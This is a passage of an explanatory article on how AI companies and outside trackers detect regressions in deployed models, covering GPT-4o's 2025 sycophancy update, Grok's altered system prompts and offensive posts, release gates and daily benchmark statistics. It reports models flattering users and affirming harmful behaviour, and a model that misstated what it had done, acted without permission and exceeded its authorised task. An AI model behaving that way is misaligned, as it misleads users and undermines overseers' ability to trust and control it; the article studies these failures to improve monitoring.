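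People can also be wrong about how much an AI tool helps them. Platformer describes a randomised trial by the research group METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. This is not direct evidence about perceived decline, because people who overestimated a tool by the same amount every month could still notice correctly when it got worse. They would wrongly perceive a decline only if their error changed, perhaps as the novelty wore off.

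Chance can produce a honeymoon phase as well. If a model succeeds at 70% of tasks, about 17% of new users will see it succeed on all of their first five. Those users may come to expect near perfection, and will probably be disappointed soon afterwards even though the model hasn't changed.

OpenAI's most useful improvement was to connect complaints to technical records. The new feedback command, released in version 0.50, let users label a result as good, bad or a bug, and let engineers trace a conversation to the exact hardware that processed it. If a cluster handled 10% of sessions but accounted for 25% of the bad reports, engineers would know to check that cluster. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

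A shared regression would increase complaints on every cluster, so OpenAI would also need to track the rate of complaints per session over time. It could not readily compare that rate with the rate before the search, because it had made the feedback command easier to use and encouraged more people to use it.

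## GPT-4o and Grok, 2025: changes in behaviour that users noticed first

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests and in an experiment that compared it with the old version on real users. The old version was a good reference for detecting the change, but nobody had compared the two versions for sycophancy.

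Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, also misbehaved several times in 2025. Most of those faults came from its system prompt, and an operator can detect a changed prompt without evaluating the chatbot's answers.

### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out its GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. From then on the whole fleet had the same fault, so comparing replicas would not have revealed it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company watched early usage and user feedback for two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the system prompt late that night as a quick partial remedy, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

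Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that a user tested ChatGPT by pretending to have an eating disorder and asking for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness, which it supplied. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even one such reply per 100,000 users would have meant 5,000 a week.

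OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

### How the training favoured flattery

In this stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

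A simplified model shows how this can happen. Let w be the weight on user feedback:

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × feedback score

Suppose an honest answer has a primary score of 0.8 and a feedback score of 0.6, while a flattering answer has 0.5 and 0.8.

| Weight on feedback | Reward for honest answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
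| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

If three changes each move a quarter of the weight towards feedback, the honest answer stays ahead after any one or two of them but falls behind after all three. Only a test of the combined model could therefore reveal the problem, because each change would pass when tested separately. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

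### What OpenAI checked before the launch

OpenAI did test the combined model, in several ways.

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on stored prompts | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Apparently no obstacle |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some found it slightly off |
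| A/B test on a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

No check in OpenAI's release process tracked sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged it. OpenAI was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not turned that research into a test that a new version had to pass.

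The testers came closest to identifying the problem, although they did not name sycophancy and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from users than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers were right in hindsight, but one case doesn't show how often such unease is a false alarm. If testers disliked every change in tone, acting on their objections would block every release. OpenAI has nevertheless promised to block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even if the evidence is qualitative or an A/B test looks good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users who want to give feedback before a launch.

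### Why the A/B test favoured the worse model

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the new or old version and runs both at the same time, so it has a proper control, as a canary release does.

But OpenAI's test measured approval. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Suppose that approval depends on how useful an answer is and how agreeable it is:

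approval = usefulness + 0.5 × agreeableness

Suppose an update lowers usefulness by 4 points and raises agreeableness by 12, and approval rises by 2 as a result. The experiment correctly shows that people like the new version more. A larger experiment would estimate the rise in approval more precisely but still would not reveal the loss of usefulness.

The ratings were also a weak test because OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of data. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably earn more of them even if it has not improved in any other way, so the ratings were least independent as a test of what had changed in training.

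Sorting the results by topic might not have helped either. Someone who asks whether to quit their job tomorrow and gets an enthusiastic yes may well press thumbs-up, so approval could rise most in the conversations with the worst advice. A longer experiment might have detected some users' later regret, and OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

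Measuring sycophancy directly isn't especially hard. For example, an operator could ask the model to assess the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's:

sycophancy = P(praise if the user wrote it) − P(praise if a stranger wrote it)

A model that ignores who wrote the essay scores zero, and nobody has to agree on how good the essay is. But the subtraction has the same weakness as peer comparison. A model that praises everything also scores zero, because the excess praise is in both terms and cancels. The test therefore also needs some essays with known flaws, so the operator can check whether the model mentions them.

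### Grok's altered instructions

In February 2025 several X users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI lets users read. It told Grok to ignore sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. The company removed the line after people pointed it out. Babuschkin considered this a success for open prompts, which is partly fair, but people outside the company had found the problem.

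The next change was much more visible. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone altered the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which largely lack evidence, in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI said the change was unauthorised and admitted that it had circumvented code review. xAI did not identify the person or publish the altered text.

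xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll that month. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not clarified whether the May 14 change had caused this.

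At about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI updated code that fed into the Grok bot, and the update unexpectedly brought back old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's account that staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. xAI does not explain whether its new monitoring team or complaints on X alerted staff, but the team did not prevent a long public failure.

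To find the cause, xAI removed instructions from the prompt and checked how Grok's behaviour changed, as Anthropic later did with the Claude Code prompt. It blamed lines telling Grok to be unafraid of offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In threads that already contained hate speech, matching the tone led Grok to add more. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

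### Comparing the running prompt with the approved one

An operator can store the approved prompt and compare it with the text the model receives. The usual tool is a hash, a short value computed from a text. Changing one character changes the hash, and with a common 256-bit hash the odds of two different texts matching by accident are about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The comparison doesn't require test questions or judging whether an answer is good.

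Comparing prompts is much more sensitive than watching answers. Suppose the line added in February affected one request in 10,000. An operator would have to sample about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of including even one affected answer, and someone would then have to notice that sources were missing from it. Comparing prompts would reveal the added line on the first request, even if that request was about an unrelated topic such as cooking.

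The operator has to compare the assembled prompt that the model receives, though. Software often builds this prompt from several pieces and inserts things like the date or the thread that the bot is answering. Those parts legitimately differ between requests, so the check has to ignore them and compare the rest. In July, a check on the stored prompt file alone could have passed while other software was adding the old instructions.

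| Incident in 2025 | What happened | How it came to light | Would comparing prompts detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | An employee added a line without approval | Users read the prompt | Yes |
| May 14 | Someone bypassed review | Users saw off-topic replies | Yes |
| July 4 weekend | xAI revised the prompt deliberately | The revised prompt was public | No, because xAI had approved it |
| July 7–8 | Other code brought back old instructions | Grok posted offensive replies | Only in the text sent to the model |
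| Mid-July, Grok 4 | Grok relied on unsuitable web searches | Grok gave odd answers about itself | No |

Czopek (2025) reported that the deliberate revision told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Comparing the deployed prompt with the approved one can't show that the approved prompt is bad. Such a comparison also wouldn't have flagged the length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code.

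Grok 4's problems did not require a change to the prompt. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the new model searched the web when asked for its surname and found the MechaHitler meme, and that when asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI edited the prompt as part of the repair.

Someone who can bypass review might also be able to edit the approved copy. Both prompts would then be bad, and the comparison would find no difference. Keeping the approved copy in a separate system, where a second person has to sign off on changes, would make such an edit harder.

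Publishing prompts lets outsiders look for bad instructions, but they can't tell whether the published version is the one in use. One of the lines that xAI blamed in July did not appear in the history of its published prompts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison concluded that xAI's manual process for updating the public copy was inadequate and suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. This would help a great deal, provided the system publishes the full prompt as assembled for the model.

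Asking a chatbot for its prompt is less reliable. When a user appeared to extract the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, Willison pointed out that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. Most companies gave outsiders even less information. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no system prompts for their most advanced systems.

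### How OpenAI tests for sycophancy now

Comparing configurations could not have stopped the GPT-4o update either, because OpenAI had approved the new weights. OpenAI needed to test the model's behaviour, and after the rollback it promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

Scores for the GPT-5 models of 2025 suggest that they are much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a third-party table, lists 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for gpt-5-main and 4 for gpt-5-thinking, where lower is better. A companion table, Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, lists reductions in sycophancy for gpt-5-main in live use of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

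The offline score fell by 64% between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, roughly matching the result of the live experiment. If the scores are percentages of sycophantic answers, about 160 prompts per model would be enough to distinguish 14.5% from 5.2%. Testing for a change that large would have taken little effort in April 2025.

Sycophancy is harder to track in 2026 because the safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) contain no sycophancy score. The closest measure is emotional reliance. OpenAI simulates long conversations with a difficult user, which develop in response to the model's replies, and measures the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. This addresses one of the more serious consequences of sycophancy, but a model could score well on it and still praise a terrible business plan.

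For other behaviour, the GPT-5.5 Instant card reports results on fixed sets of difficult prompts. The share of acceptable answers fell from 85.7% to 80.6% for sexual content, a statistically significant drop. It fell further for hate, from 90.4% to 82.7%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

This is possible because OpenAI uses an exact McNemar test, which depends only on the prompts that one model passes and the other fails. Suppose that in a set of 100 prompts, the old model alone passes 15 and the new model alone passes 7. The score has fallen by 8 points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time. With 400 prompts and the same proportions, this would happen only about once in a thousand times. A fall that isn't statistically significant may therefore be a real regression that the test was too small to detect. OpenAI's description of GPT-5.5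 Instant as comparable to its predecessor on hate is more reassuring than the evidence justifies.

OpenAI also tests new versions on live traffic, and it now looks at more than user approval. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the previous default model in the simulated conversations about self-harm. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance during its online experiment. It released the model and promised to keep monitoring it and to investigate why the two results differed.

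Both results could be right, because the simulated conversations are deliberately difficult and a failure that is common in them may be rare in ordinary use. Suppose undesirable responses double from 1 to 2 in 100,000 conversations. An experiment with a million conversations on each version would find 10 and 20 cases on average, and would miss the doubling about half the time. As in April 2025, good live results outweighed a warning from another test, although this time the live experiment measured the property in question.

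Offline tests also produce false alarms. GPT-5.5, a different model from GPT-5.5 Instant, scored low on a test for hateful content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* traces the low score to requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's policies allow. Before release, OpenAI also estimated how often disallowed content would appear when GPT-5.5 handled traffic resembling real use.

### A release that failed the standard

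On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to the Wall Street Journal's report, carried by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone, but less honest than its immediate predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, adds that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

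OpenAI treated its alignment standards as minimums. If s is the model's score on a property and b is the minimum for that property, the rule is

release only if s ≥ b for every property

An average would let gains in some areas offset losses in others. Suppose a new model gains 6 points in capability and 4 in persistence, but loses 3 in honesty and 3 in staying within its authorised task. Its average rises by a point, but it may now be below two of the minimums. Fixed minimums also prevent small losses from building up over several versions when each loss would pass a comparison with the previous version. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off here, because a model that stops to ask permission too often will seem lazy.

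OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A later model can't improve on that score, but a model that never exceeds its target in a test may still do so in practice. Even after 300 cases without a violation, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

Strict minimum scores can also lead a company to reject a good model, because a model that has to pass many tests may fail one by chance. Rerunning the failed tests until the model passes could let bad models through too, so the company needs enough cases in each test to make chance failures rare.

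*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The news reports give neither the scores nor the minimums, so outsiders can't judge how close it came. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had also updated some of its alignment evaluations by September 22 and published GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions, so a later model could face the same tests as its predecessor.

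## Daily benchmarks run by outsiders

Anyone can give a commercial AI model the same tasks repeatedly and publish the scores, and several outsiders now do this every day. Unlike AI companies, which can test their models before and after every change, customers see only the finished product. A fixed test set can still reveal a shared regression, but the scores are noisy, and few outsiders can afford enough runs to detect a small decline.

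### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known early attempt compared only two dates. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI still offered both versions to programmers as snapshots, so the researchers could give them identical questions. These are the results for GPT-4:

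| Task | Questions | What counted | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 500 | Correct answer | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Sensitive requests | 100 | Direct answer | 21% | 5% |
| Easy programming problems | 50 | Code that ran as written and passed the tests | 52% | 10% |
| Visual puzzles | 467 | Exact solution | about 25% | 27.4% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy on prime numbers rose from 7.4% to 86.8%, while GPT-4's fell. Many people took GPT-4's decline as proof that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

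Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In most cases neither version did the arithmetic. In one March answer, GPT-4 listed all the divisors it needed to check, then answered that the number was prime without dividing by any of them.

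In a revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. If its results on the primes were the same as in the original study, it recognised about 70% of the composites in March and almost all of them in June. The March version could therefore distinguish primes from composites to some extent, while the June version called nearly every number composite. Narayanan and Kapoor had used harder composites, with no factor below 30, which may be why they found no such ability in the March version.

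Their broader objection was that a model's behaviour can change without any loss of ability. Companies regularly fine-tune a model, training it further to adjust how it responds, and this can suppress an ability that a different prompt would still bring out. The June version ignored an instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to fewer than four. On the programming problems, it put extra quotation marks around its code, which caused the automatic judge to reject it. The study did not check whether the code inside the quotation marks was correct.

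For a customer whose software ran that code automatically, this was still a regression. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that people get little comfort from hearing that an ability still exists if their prompts no longer work. But removing quotation marks is much easier than restoring a lost skill, so a tracker needs to keep the answers as well as the scores. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

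Two snapshots also can't show when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) describes an early attempt to track this by recording ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks in monthly and daily evaluations.

### MarginLab's 50 tasks a day

MarginLab, which has no ties to the AI companies, tests Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of programming jobs from real software projects. Anthropic's account of its August 2025 faults prompted the project. MarginLab chose tasks that Claude was unlikely to have seen in training. It runs the public program without a harness of its own, so the test covers the same software that customers use. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying that it always uses the latest release and the best available model.

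In late January 2026, MarginLab reported that the pass rate of Claude Code, then running Opus 4.5, had fallen from 58% to 54% over 655 runs. It labelled the fall statistically significant. Hundreds of comments followed on Hacker News under the title *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, and frontpage reproduces the discussion.

To judge the claim, start with a single day. If each run passes with probability p, independently of the others, the standard error of the pass rate over n runs is

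standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50 runs and a true rate of 56%, the standard error is 7.0 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 13.8 points, so a system that has not regressed could score anywhere from 42% to 70% on an ordinary day. One commenter called the daily figures meaningless, which is fair if the aim is to detect a four-point drop.

Over 655 runs the standard error shrinks to 1.9 points. A fall of 4 points is then 2.1 standard errors (z = 2.1), which chance would produce about 4% of the time. This is just enough for the usual threshold of 5%. But the calculation treats the 58% baseline as exact, and a user called crazygringo pointed out that MarginLab had estimated the baseline too. If it also rested on 655 runs, the standard error of the difference is

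√(1.9² + 1.9²) = 2.7 points

The fall is now only 1.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

Another user asked why the chart began on January 8 when Opus 4.5 had come out in November. MarginLab may not have started testing until January. But if scores in the baseline week were high by chance, later scores would drift down towards the true rate without any change in Claude.

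Then Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, announced that Anthropic had fixed a harness fault, which it had introduced on January 26 and rolled back on January 28. The dates don't fit MarginLab's result very well, though the announcement appeared to confirm it. Three days of testing are about 150 runs, less than a quarter of the 655. To lower the overall rate by 4 points, the fault would have had to lower it by about 17 points on those three days. That is possible for a bad harness fault, but Thariq did not say how bad it was or what it did, and some users said they had noticed problems earlier. MarginLab may have detected a real fault or reported noise in the same week that one occurred.

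When asked, Thariq said that Anthropic did test for such degradation itself, but that harnesses are hard to evaluate because people use them for many different tasks. Anthropic had since added evaluations to catch this fault.

### How many runs a small decline takes

To plan a comparison between two periods, an operator needs to choose the smallest fall worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% threshold, the number of runs in each period is

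n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Because the size of the fall is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of runs.

| Fall from 56% to | Runs in each period | Days in each period at 50 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | about 390 | 8 |
| 51% | about 1,560 | 31 |
| 53% | about 4,300 | 86 |
| 55% | about 39,000 | 775 |

Detecting a three-point fall takes nearly three months of data before the change and another three months after it, but Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026 lasted between four days and five weeks. With 655 runs in each period, as in January, the chance of detecting a real four-point fall is only about 31%.

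MarginLab publishes weekly and monthly totals to reduce noise. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, it requires a change of 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 points for 350 runs and 2.3 points for 1,400. The simple formula gives slightly higher figures for the two longer periods, 5.2 and 2.6 points. If the baseline has no more runs than the period being tested, those thresholds should rise to about 7.4 and 3.7 points.

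A co-creator of SWE-bench, the benchmark on which SWE-Bench-Pro builds, criticised the sample size in the discussion. Posting as ofirpress, he recommended running a set of 300 tasks five or ten times a day. At 1,500 to 3,000 task runs a day, MarginLab could collect 4,300 in one and a half to three days.

It would also be expensive. MarginLab's developer estimated that 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices, or $2 to $3 each, and ran them on a $200-a-month subscription instead. At API prices, the larger test would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. DailyBench, another outside tracker, stopped after 40 days because of cost. Some cheaper tests can detect that a model has changed, but they can't show whether it got worse.

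The same commenter noted that overloaded servers could also change the score. Other users replied that overload affects customers too, so a tracker should measure it. Both points are reasonable, because overload can have different effects. If the server refuses a request, the customer waits and tries again, so counting the refusal as a wrong answer exaggerates the harm. If the company responds to heavy load by giving worse answers, excluding those answers would hide the decline that the test is meant to detect.

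*Did They Nerf Claude?* gives Claude 50 expert-level science questions twice a day. Its operator removed 27 past results: six that had used 200 questions instead of 50, and 21 affected by usage limits or server failures. Removing them keeps the series consistent. But if the servers also give poorer answers when they are close to failing, removing the 21 results makes the service look better than it was. A tracker could avoid this by publishing failed requests as a separate series.

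### Repeating the same tasks

The calculations so far assume that runs are independent and equally likely to pass. Neither assumption is quite true when a tracker repeats the same tasks every day.

Some tasks are easy enough that Claude always passes, and others are beyond it. Those tasks add nothing to the day-to-day noise. If task i passes with probability pᵢ, the standard error of the score on this particular set of n tasks is

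standard error = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

Suppose Claude always passes 20 of the 50 tasks, always fails 14, and passes each of the other 16 half the time. Its average is still 56%, but the standard error is 4.0 points instead of 7.0, and the daily margin shrinks from 13.8 points to 7.8. Detecting a three-point fall takes about 1,400 runs in each period, or 28 days, instead of 4,300. The analyst must compare each task with its own earlier results to get this benefit, which is called pairing. OpenAI's test for comparing two models on fixed prompts uses the same idea.

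A paired test can show that Claude has become worse at these 50 tasks, but extending the result to programming in general requires a larger variety of tasks. This is a reason to run 300 different tasks rather than the same 50 six times.

Errors can also be correlated within a day, which adds to the noise. A slow server or a bad release may affect all 50 runs at once. By the earlier formula for correlated voters, a correlation of only 0.02 between runs on the same day would make 50 runs about as informative as 25 independent ones. Spreading repeats of a task over the day helps more than running it ten times in the same hour, since runs in the same hour share the same conditions. It would also test the popular suspicion that Claude gets worse when the American day begins.

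LiveNerf, an open-source tracker, did the most to select informative tasks. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, describes screening 2,336 questions in science, mathematics and other subjects by asking Opus 5.5 each one four times. The model answered about 93% correctly on the first attempt, and it got about 97% of the questions either right all four times or wrong all four times. NinjaHawk built the daily test from 78 questions that the model got right only some of the time, and added a control group of 12.

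| Period | Accuracy | Change from first period | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 58.4% | | |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 | 1.8 |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 | 1.8 |

Neither change met the threshold NinjaHawk set in advance. The standard error was 1.8 points, compared with about 2.5 if all the runs had been independent and equally likely to pass, so repeating questions apparently made the test more precise. Even so, a fall would have to be about 5 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

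The 78 questions are about 3% of those screened, so if only such borderline questions were affected, a 5-point fall on them would lower accuracy on the full set by less than 0.2 points. LiveNerf is therefore good evidence against a widespread decline in Opus 5.5's ability to answer exam-style questions during that month. It is weaker evidence about long programming sessions, where Claude has to read files and remember what it was doing.

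### False alarms from looking every day

A daily tracker creates another statistical problem because people look at it every day. The usual 5% threshold allows a 2.5% chance of a false fall and a 2.5% chance of a false rise each time. After 30 independent daily checks on a healthy system, the chance of at least one false fall is

1 − 0.975³⁰ = 53%

Over a year there would be about nine. Somebody will notice each of them, and probably post it.

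Looking only at the monthly average avoids most false alarms but can delay the discovery of a serious fault. The CUSUM rule, short for cumulative sum, is a compromise that factories have long used to monitor production. It adds up how far each day's score falls below the baseline, less a small allowance, and never lets the total go below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + baseline − scoreₜ − allowance)

The alarm fires when S exceeds a chosen limit. In this invented series, the baseline is 56, the allowance is 3.5 and the limit is 35, all in percentage points. The system gets worse on day 4.

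| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 58 | 52 | 60 | 48 | 52 | 44 | 50 | 44 | 54 | 46 | 46 |
| S | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 | 13.5 | 16 | 24.5 | 23 | 29.5 | 36 |

The alarm fires on day 11. No single score is more than 12 points below the baseline, so checking each day separately, with a margin of 13.8 points, would not have raised an alarm.

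With daily noise of 7 points, these settings produce a false alarm about once every 900 days on average and detect a lasting 7-point fall in about 10 days. Smaller falls take longer to detect, averaging about 38 days for a 3-point fall even when CUSUM is tuned for that size and the same rate of false alarms. CUSUM uses the data efficiently, so another rule could not do much better with 50 runs a day. These figures assume an exactly known baseline, which a new tracker doesn't have.

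A different method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often people check the results. To test for a fall in the pass rate from 56% to 53%, the tester starts with a total of 1, multiplies it by 53/56 after every pass and by 47/44 after every failure, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. If the true rate is still 56%, the expected total stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the true rate is 53%, the total typically reaches 20 after about 1,650 runs, or 33 days.

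The weakness is that the total shrinks while the system is healthy. After 50 healthy days it would typically be about 1/90, and a fault that began then would take another 50 days just to bring it back to 1. CUSUM avoids this by resetting at zero, but this means it will eventually raise some false alarms. CUSUM seems the better choice for a tracker meant to run for years and catch faults that can begin at any time.

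AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes a service that monitors 25 models with the Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM. It tests coding every four hours, with seven attempts at each of seven tasks, and tests reasoning and tool use once a day. Each model has one detector each for coding, reasoning and tool use, 75 in total. None had fired as of November 8, 2026.

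The Page-Hinkley test compares each day's score with the running mean of the scores so far. AI Stupid Level uses an allowance of 0.01 and, for coding and reasoning, a limit of 0.30. If scores run from 0 to 1 without noise and every past day counts equally in the mean, a fall of 0.05 after 30 healthy days sets off the alarm on the 10th day of lower scores, and a fall of 0.03 sets it off on the 27th. A fall of 0.02 never sets it off, because the lower scores pull down the mean before the accumulated shortfall can reach the limit.

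None of the 75 detectors raised an alarm, which is good evidence that none of these models suffered a large, lasting decline on the service's tasks while the detectors were running, but doesn't rule out small declines. The service also has a faster test for sudden collapses. Every hour, it asks each model two fixed questions and checks for a fall of at least 12 points. In a replay of past data, this test caught all 22 artificial falls from 100 to 50, with a median delay of four hours. Falls that large are rare, though, and users would probably notice them within hours anyway.

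### The tracker's reading in April 2026

MarginLab's tracker was running when Anthropic made the changes that worsened Claude Code in spring 2026. On April 6, StanAngeloff reported in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker's status was "Nominal". *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) cites the same reading as evidence that benchmarks can look normal while users get worse results.

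MarginLab's sample size is enough to explain its reading that day, when two of Anthropic's changes were active, a lower default effort and a caching bug. The lower effort had reduced scores only slightly in Anthropic's own tests. If it lowered MarginLab's pass rate by two points, even a month of results would probably not have crossed the threshold. The caching bug appeared only after an hour's pause, which automated tests rarely include.

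The length limit took effect ten days later and lasted long enough for about 250 runs. Even with a perfect baseline, the 95% margin for that many runs is about 6 points, about twice the drop that Anthropic found. MarginLab was unlikely to detect any of the three changes.

A commenter in StanAngeloff's thread suspected that Anthropic might give benchmarks better service than customers, either because the tracker paid API prices or because Anthropic could recognise its requests. There is no evidence that this happened. MarginLab used an ordinary subscription when it tested Opus 4.5, which makes the first explanation less likely. The second is harder to rule out, because Anthropic could easily recognise the same 50 tasks arriving every day.

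In the January discussion on frontpage, users suggested running the tests from several accounts. That would make it harder for a company to give the tracker special treatment, and it would also help show when a change affects only some accounts. If a company tries a new setting on 10% of accounts, a tracker with one account has a 90% chance of missing the experiment. If its account is included, the tracker will wrongly report that everyone's service has changed.

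Another suggestion was to check the test itself by running the same tasks on a frozen model whose weights outsiders control. If that model's score also fell, the cause would probably be the test machines or the marking rather than a change at Anthropic.

The choice of software version also determines what a tracker can detect. MarginLab installs each new release of Claude Code, so a drop in its score could come from either the harness or the model. LiveNerf keeps one version of Claude Code fixed, so a drop would point to the model or its servers, but LiveNerf would miss a bad system prompt in a new release. Running the same tasks both ways would separate harness faults from model or server faults, but would cost twice as much.

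### A new baseline for each model

Trackers lose continuity when the company releases a new model. MarginLab always switches to the latest model, so a fall relative to the old model's baseline might reflect the new model, a harness fault, or both. Setting a new baseline addresses this problem but defines the new model's first weeks as normal.

In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown sets each baseline at the median of the first 14 days after a release. On the daily programming test, the baseline was about 54% for Opus 4.6 and about 65% for Opus 4.7. Claude Code then fell to 52% over roughly a week, a drop of 13 points from the new baseline that would have looked like only two points against the old one.

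Brown calls the fall statistically significant. But if the test had 50 tasks a day, a single score of 52% would be 1.9 standard errors below 65%, just short of the usual threshold, and Brown picked it from a long series of daily scores. A whole week near 52% would be much stronger evidence. Brown also sells access to competing models and recommends the service to people worried about drift, which is another reason to see that week's daily results before accepting the conclusion.

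The same article describes the performance of OpenAI's Codex as flat, with baselines of 58%, 54% and 56% for three successive models. With 50 tasks a day, each 14-day baseline would include 700 runs, and the difference between two baselines would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. The drop from 58% to 54% is therefore compatible with no change, but also with a real loss of several points. Since each model gets its own baseline, a loss between releases would never trigger an alarm.

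This may have mattered in early 2026. Most of the decline in Laurenzo's logs came soon after the switch to Opus 4.6. A tracker that set its baseline for Opus 4.6 in late February would have included the worse behaviour in that baseline and correctly shown no further decline.

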